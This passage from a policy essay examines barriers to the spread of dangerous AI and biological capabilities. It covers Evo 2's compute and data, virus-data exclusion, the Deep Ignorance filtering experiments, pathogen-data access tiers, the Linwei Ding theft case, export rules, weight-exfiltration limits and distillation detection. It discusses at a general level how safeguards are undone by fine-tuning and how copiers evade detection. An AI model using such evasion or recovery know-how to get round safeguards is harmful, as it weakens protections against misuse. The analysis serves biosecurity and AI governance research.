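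These cases are weak evidence about small or secretive groups. Xiaomi's team of about 100 is the closest case, but it had a large company's money, could recruit under its own name and could buy any legally available service. Meta could ask more than 1,000 doctors for help without arousing suspicion, and xAI could work with Cursor, which xAI's owner could later buy. A group that has to hide can do very little of this, and without an experienced recruit it is less likely to be able to deal with several barriers at once.

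## Biological models, where data matters more than compute

Meta, xAI and Xiaomi were building general models, which take a lot of compute. A biological foundation model, which could be dangerous in only one field, can take much less. It learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. For DNA, each token is one of the four bases, written A, C, G and T, and the model learns to predict the next one. Researchers can then use it for many tasks.

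One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released with Nvidia, Stanford and other partners in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a version with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion DNA bases. The model can estimate whether a mutation does damage by comparing the probabilities it gives to the original and altered sequences. A mutation that makes the sequence much less probable has probably disrupted something that evolution preserved. This helps identify harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Most biological models have similarly benign purposes. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, protein engineering and small-molecule design account for about half of those in its database.

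### Compute is the smaller problem

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger Evo 2 took about

$$6 \times 40 \times 10^9 \times 9.3 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. This is approximate, because the rule is meant for Transformers and Evo 2 has a different architecture. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives a figure for an earlier protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that works out at about $6 \times 10^{23}$.

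| Model | Trained mainly on | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Text | $1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | $4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| OpenAI o1 (a guess) | Text | $4 \times 10^{25}$ |

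Evo 2 therefore took about half as much compute as R1 and perhaps a twentieth as much as o1, which is two years old. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, allowed for this difference by requiring developers to report biological models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models.

If Evo 2's developers used their chips as efficiently as the Olmo team did, the larger model's final training run would have cost about \$5 million at \$2 per chip-hour, and the smaller version's about \$200,000. Experiments might bring the larger model's total to \$15 million, if they took the same share of compute as in Olmo 3's pre-training. Many universities and companies could raise that much.

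Training compute for the largest biological models is also growing more slowly than it used to. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that it had grown 8- to 10-fold a year. In a later dataset of 361 models, Epoch AI found growth of about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for the largest protein language models, and about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for specialised models such as AlphaFold. The later estimates are rough, and Epoch AI had compute figures for fewer than half of the 361 models. A shortage of useful data could explain the slowdown, but so could limited research budgets.

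### Why data may run out first

DNA sequences are plentiful, and Evo 2's developers released their whole training dataset. But a sequence doesn't come with a description of what it does. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, which takes laboratories, trained staff and time. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Judd (2026) points out in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that even in the United States, a leading producer of biological data, institutions keep much of it in separate and incompatible collections.

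Synthetic data are a poorer substitute here than in mathematics or programming, because software can't cheaply check a prediction about a living cell.

Choosing the data also takes knowledge of biology. Brixi and colleagues found that training on the raw genomes of complex organisms gave poor results, because most of that DNA lies outside genes, so they gave more weight to sequences in and around genes. An engineer who knew only about language models might have kept adding compute instead of changing the data.

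Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that controlling data may be one of the best ways to limit dangerous biological models, because compute and code are getting easier to obtain while new biological data remain expensive. They assume that the most worrying abilities will depend on experimental measurements, but acknowledge that this could be wrong. Some existing models make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models can do this more generally, scarce experimental data will hold back fewer developers than Bloomfield and colleagues expect.

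### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants. Brixi and colleagues wanted to release the model openly without spreading the ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause human disease.

They measured the effect in several ways, beginning with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the base that actually comes at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ bases is

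$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded kinds of virus. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and one that guesses evenly among the four bases has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's probabilities also did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well proteins from human viruses work, although they did for bacterial and human proteins. When the team tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses, the results were essentially random. Later work suggests that exclusions like this one reduce the risk but are not permanent.

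The exclusion makes Evo 2 equally unhelpful to someone studying those viruses to design a vaccine. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also notes that exclusion generally means dropping large amounts of data, whereas the most competitive models train on everything available. That may be one reason so few developers exclude data. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, report that fewer than 3% of the 360 or so models in Epoch AI's dataset had any safeguards, which is about ten models at most. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

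### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Ordinary language models also learn biology, from papers and web pages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether removing some of that text would leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

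A keyword list flagged 8.4% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.4% of those for a shorter final stage. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. A weaker version had a small classifier review the flagged documents in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

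The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though safeguards added after training suppressed the answers more than filtering did. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

The gap also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which many companies do for ordinary reasons, quickly undid those safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

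O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not many, only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on. They think a shortage of good data would be a bigger obstacle than compute for someone trying to reverse the filtering. The harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than \$200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise. Filtered models could still use information included in their input, and none of the safeguards withstood every combination of attacks. The models were also small, text-only, and weaker than other open models of their size, so a frontier model might behave differently.

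Newer experiments mostly found similar results, but on even smaller models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out and also trained the model not to predict it. A billion-parameter model given both treatments needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one given filtering alone.

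Other researchers doubt that removal is the right approach. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and useful biology share too many words and concepts for a filter to separate them cleanly. It proposes marking dangerous passages during training so that the model learns what to refuse. The model still contains the knowledge, so this method is less attractive for a model that anyone can download and change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete before release, while keeping a complete version for trusted users. That experiment used models of at most 254 million parameters and removed harmless subjects, such as Spanish.

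All these methods depend on the developer choosing to use them. If nine developers filter their open-weight models and a tenth releases an equally capable one without filtering, anyone who wants the missing knowledge can use the tenth.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues would instead restrict some data before they reach any developer. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

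| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance |

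For the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that keeps the data inside. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, but not for large AI training runs. An independent US board would write the rules, which would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants.

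Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the *Science* article that proposed the framework, suggests slightly weaker support. The researchers had called for data controls in general, and the article then built on that call.

Controls on data would place some burden on researchers. Secure systems with enough compute to train AI models are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can comply. They also point out that US committees that control access to genetic data can take months to decide, and they therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The *Science* article, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), warns against excluding researchers at poorer institutions and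 in poorer countries.

Delays could be most harmful at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine developers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide whether to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. This is a strong objection to case-by-case exceptions, though an exception that applied automatically to any new human disease might avoid the problem.

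Another objection is that nobody can recall data that are already public. The proposal therefore covers only new data, so it would do nothing about models that developers can train on existing collections. It could still matter a lot if the next generation of models depends on much larger datasets that don't exist yet, as Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, expects. She considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would also restrict access to the riskiest finished models, including those trained on old data, unless their developers have already released them.

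### From a design to an organism

Someone with a dangerous model would still have only a design, like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. Turning a biological design into something that works takes laboratory skill, much of it tacit, and cheaper compute or a better dataset doesn't directly provide that skill.

Skilled scientists find this difficult too. In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* noted that nobody had made a genome generated by Evo 2 and tested it in living cells. Researchers have since tested AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, about 5.6% according to ScienceBlog, so roughly 270 failed. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that making large DNA molecules and putting them into cells is still slow and expensive.

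For a small group that has to stay hidden, laboratory work may therefore be a greater obstacle than any part of building the model. But AI could weaken this barrier too. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI is making advanced biological work possible for more people, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories. Most of these people mean no harm, but they could still cause an accident with a dangerous organism.

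## Whether policy can keep these barriers up

Restricting pathogen data is one way to maintain a barrier deliberately. Governments and companies have also tried to restrict access to skilled people, their knowledge, and the answers that closed models give. How well such restrictions can work depends largely on how many people have the restricted resource and whether anyone would notice it being transferred.

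### Keeping people where they are

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving, often six months or a year. The delay also gives what they know time to go out of date. Trade secrets in AI seem to last less than a year against capable followers, so a one-year agreement could outlast many of the secrets it protects.

California, home to most of the leading American developers, has refused to enforce noncompete agreements since 1872. British courts will enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some departing staff in Britain to noncompetes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

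Michigan provides some evidence on how much non-competes stop people from changing employers. In 1985 the state began to enforce them, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, who probably resemble AI researchers more closely. But Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that enforcement also drove inventors to states that did not enforce non-competes. An AI researcher could also move to a country whose courts would ignore an American contract.

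Immigration rules can keep foreigners from learning a skill or encourage those who have learned it to stay, but doing both is hard. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 it also imposed a \$100,000 payment on new petitions to bring workers from abroad on H-1B visas, which many engineers use. China opened a new visa for young science graduates the next month.

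More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had worked only in China, so American visa rules could not have prevented their training. Rules that make it harder to stay in the United States may also send home people who already know how to lead a large training run. If the goal is to keep the number of organisations able to build dangerous systems small, it is usually better for these people to stay at companies that are already capable.

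China has reportedly tried to stop its AI experts from leaving. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A government can do this fairly easily when it knows who the important experts are and controls the airports.

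Travel limits may make researchers abroad hesitate to return to a country they might not be able to leave. Headhunters still moved more researchers from the United States to China in the following year than in the year before, though the number might have risen faster without the reports. Travel limits also can't stop remote conversations, and some laboratories that copied the TEA laser got part of the help they needed by telephone.

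### The case against Linwei Ding

Trade-secret law punishes people who take confidential knowledge with them when they leave an employer. It generally doesn't apply to people who work out the same thing independently, so it would not have stopped DeepSeek from developing its own version of o1's recipe. The owner also has to show that the information was secret and that they took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

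The best-known AI prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that let thousands of chips train one model together. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. Without such files, new developers would have to learn slowly how to run a large cluster or hire someone to teach them.

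Ding founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan while he still worked for Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China promoting the company.

A grand jury first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* lists seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026, after an 11-day trial.

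In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found too little evidence of that, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus a day, above that range. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

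The sentence came more than four years after the first upload. If secrets like those Ding uploaded stay useful about as long as training recipes do, any competitor who received them could have used them until they were obsolete, before a court acted. Prosecution can therefore only deter theft, and a year in prison is a modest deterrent in an industry where companies have offered researchers nine-figure pay.

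On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the venture firm MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry responded by promising "necessary measures" but did not specify any, as reported in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Such sanctions might make investors more careful about whom they fund, which a prison sentence for one engineer would not do.

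Laboratories also sue employees who leave for rivals, but it is very difficult to prove that an idea an employee remembered was used in a rival's training run. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of taking secrets about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, a restriction that a non-compete agreement could not have imposed in California. xAI then sued OpenAI. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had described what its former employees did but did not allege enough to show that OpenAI had obtained or used its secrets. The judge allowed xAI to file a new complaint.

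### Export rules and published papers

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, the law can treat the explanation as an export to the colleague's country. But the rules don't apply to published information, such as papers, books and software that anyone can download.

People have long used this exemption to get around controls. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export. Volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Narrowing the exemption would also raise constitutional problems, because some American courts have treated source code as a form of speech.

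In January 2025, the Biden administration made the clearest attempt to control finished AI models by requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, because their weights are published, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. If open models match each frontier model within about a year of its release, the rule would cover each closed model for only about that long.

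The rule never had much chance to work. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement instead tightened controls on compute, requiring a licence for chips in any data centre that provides companies based in China with more than the processing power of about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export.

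The department could set a numerical limit for chips because inspectors can count them, which they cannot do with the ideas in an engineer's head.

### Security and silence

Whether or not a licence is required, a developer can protect its weights by limiting how fast data can leave the system that holds them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

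The same method does almost nothing to protect a recipe. Twenty pages of settings might take up 100 kilobytes, which would leak out in a tenth of a second, and an employee could memorize the most important lines. To protect recipes, a developer has to limit which employees see them, and this slows its research. Security that protects weights from criminals may also fail against a major government. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to breaking into its suppliers.

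Developers can also decide not to publish. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it worried about misuse. Two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of similar size in August, after using about \$50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months for commercial reasons.

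Secrecy may have worked better in nuclear physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite themselves and got a less favourable result, and their programme relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, and a correct German measurement would have ended its effect. Still, very few laboratories could make such measurements, whereas many companies can test a training method.

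Withholding an AI method keeps it secret only until another developer finds it and chooses to publish. An agreement among American companies alone would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its recipe for R1.

### Treaties that restrict research

A treaty could bind companies and governments that would never hold back voluntarily. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and restrict research into more efficient training. The research restriction is needed because, if algorithms keep improving, a run under a fixed compute limit will eventually produce a dangerous system.

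Even an imperfect ban could have a large effect. An organisation with a hundredth of the compute it needs would wait two years if the requirement fell tenfold a year, but just over four if a treaty slowed the fall to threefold a year. Most researchers would probably obey the law, and journals and conferences would stop spreading new methods.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Inspectors can look for a data centre with 100,000 chips, but about half the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight chips, which fit in one server. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. A small team working on training methods would be much easier to hide than that programme.

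A government that cheated would also gain more as the ban got more effective, because its secret improvements would put it further ahead of everyone else. For these reasons, a cap on large training runs seems much easier to verify than a ban on ideas. But the cap would gradually lose its value if the ban failed.

### Guarding a model's answers

The owner of a closed model sees every request, so distillation should be easier to control than research. In their September advisory, the American agencies ask companies to watch for signs of copying, change what suspected copiers receive, and share information with each other. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of these signs, including accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

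The agencies suggest that a company could give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or quietly send their requests to a weaker model. That makes the copied data less useful, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and no explanation. The copiers may also notice, because according to NSA, CISA and FBI, they already test the quality of the answers to detect this. The agencies also report that the copiers' software automatically switches to another route when a company blocks one.

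Sharing information should help AI companies detect model copying, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

Small campaigns are much harder to detect. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from o1. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Spread over a month, 5,000 answers would be about 167 a day, which an ordinary business customer might easily request.

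Even a large reduction in copying may leave a follower with enough examples to learn from. If Anthropic's new safeguards work as well as it claims, they would cut Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99%, leaving 1.5 million to 15 million. That is still more than the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Not every exchange makes a useful example, so the safeguards may limit copying more than this comparison suggests, but a follower that chose its questions carefully could still learn a lot.

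### Bills, threats and counter-threats

Congress has considered penalties for copying AI models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract results from American models, and consider sanctions against them. It had evidently not become law by mid-November, because Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

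A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would ask the standards agency NIST to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary methods of preventing them. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the agency would have 180 days to start consulting companies and no deadline for finishing. The 180 days alone is much longer than DeepSeek's alleged campaign in July, which lasted 14 days.

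The Trump administration has threatened to act without a new law. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. For Moonshot, this could mean losing American chips, software and cloud services, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. The threat therefore depends on control of compute and will weaken as a follower needs fewer chips or can buy good ones elsewhere. American officials already allege that Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, one of the five countries that November's export rule singled out for new licences.

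China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. In private, the two governments sounded slightly closer. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to the Reuters investigation. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked a regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

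Fedasiuk argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that the United States should punish fraud, such as using fake accounts to evade detection, but not ban distillation itself, which means training one model on another's answers. Any legitimate customer can use a model's answers this way, so he thinks a ban would be unenforceable. He also thinks a ban that did work would protect two or three large companies from competitors. Governments can more easily prove that someone used thousands of false identities than prove what a model was trained on.

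Fedasiuk also thinks that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it, because these companies do serious research of their own. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed. Nobody has measured how much distillation has contributed, but Fedasiuk's view fits better with what DeepSeek has disclosed about its methods.

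### Whether controls defeat themselves

No law can recall an open-weight model or a complete recipe after its release. Policy therefore can't control knowledge that is already public, which is mostly what a follower needs. It might still control what nobody has released yet, but the controls have to be in place before a developer reaches the dangerous level, and that is when it is hardest to show that they are necessary.

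Restrictions can also push skilled people and investment towards rivals. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. The United States kept him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. His general ability and experience evidently mattered more than any details he had forgotten. An AI researcher who had led several large training runs would probably be just as useful after a year away, even if training methods had changed.

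A government should worry more about controls that push people out if those people are likely to join an organisation that cannot yet train a large model, such as an inexperienced government laboratory, than one that already can, such as ByteDance.

Secrecy also makes safety research harder. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments and the studies of Olmo 3's intermediate versions both relied on full access to the training process. Outsiders have that access to a closed laboratory's models only if the developer invites them in, and the developer chooses whom to trust and may decide what they can publish. To explain why a model misbehaves, outsiders would often need the same secrets that show how to make it more capable.

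Some of these measures hinder outside researchers more than others. Protecting weights from thieves hinders them very little, because they didn't have access to a closed model's weights in the first place, but a ban on publishing training methods would hinder them a great deal. A government could reduce the conflict between secrecy and outside research by requiring developers to publish test results and incidents while letting them keep their training methods secret.

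### When a few months are worth having

Supporters of controls often reply that a delay is valuable even if it is short. George Whitesides, one of the sponsors of the AI Cyber Defense Act, says that each month of keeping adversaries from stealing American progress is a month to build safeguards. This is true only under certain conditions. Suppose that defenders need $D$ months to prepare after a leader first reaches a dangerous capability, and that the first careless or hostile follower gets it after $F$ months. The period without adequate defences is

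$$E = \max(0,\ D - F)$$

If it takes nine months to find and fix the software flaws that a new model can exploit, and the follower gets the same capability after six, people are exposed for three months. A control that delays the follower by three months eliminates that exposure, and a longer delay adds nothing. If the capability is designing a pathogen, and good enough defences take ten years to build, the same control shortens the exposure from 114 months to 111.

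$F$ is also the time taken by the fastest route. Better protection against distillation might delay one company from month six to month nine. But if someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model in month seven, the protection adds only one month of delay. It adds none if the company would have spent those three months looking for someone to lead its training run anyway.

A delay also helps only if someone uses it. Hansen argues that limits on distillation would let the United States develop AI more safely, but American companies might instead spend the extra months racing each other. A few months are therefore most valuable when defenders already have a plan that takes about that long, as they might for fixing software flaws.

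### Where a control could work

A barrier is easiest to maintain when a few organisations hold it and someone can see it move:

| What a government might control | Who holds it | Whether anyone can see it move | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of closed models | A handful of developers | Yes, if the developer monitors its network | Good, except against the strongest states |
| Answers from closed models | A handful of developers | Large campaigns, but not small ones | Fair |
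| New pathogen data | A limited number of laboratories | Yes, if scientists use managed systems | Good if rules come before release |
| Commissioned data and environments | Dozens of suppliers | Yes, through sales contracts | Fair, and largely untried |
| People who can lead large runs | A few hundred people | Job changes, but not advice | Poor in countries where people can leave freely |
| Recipes and tacit know-how | Thousands of employees | Rarely | Poor |
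| Published papers and open weights | Anyone | No | None after release |

Governments could require suppliers of expert data and reinforcement-learning environments to check who is buying tasks in fields such as hacking and biology, much as banks check their customers. This option has been neglected. Contracts leave records, and ordinary office tasks could stay unregulated. The effect would be limited, because a developer can generate many hacking tasks automatically and a Chinese supplier could replace an American one. But a group that has to stay hidden already struggles to buy such tasks, and customer checks would make it harder with little burden on anyone else.

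Governments can also control open-weight models, but only before their release. Few developers can train a model near the frontier, and each release is deliberate and public, so a government could require tests for dangerous abilities first. The rule would have to cover China as well as the United States, because Chinese developers now release many of the strongest open models. China has a reason to refuse, since those releases win its companies customers abroad, but it also has reason to keep criminal groups from getting a model that can attack its power grid.
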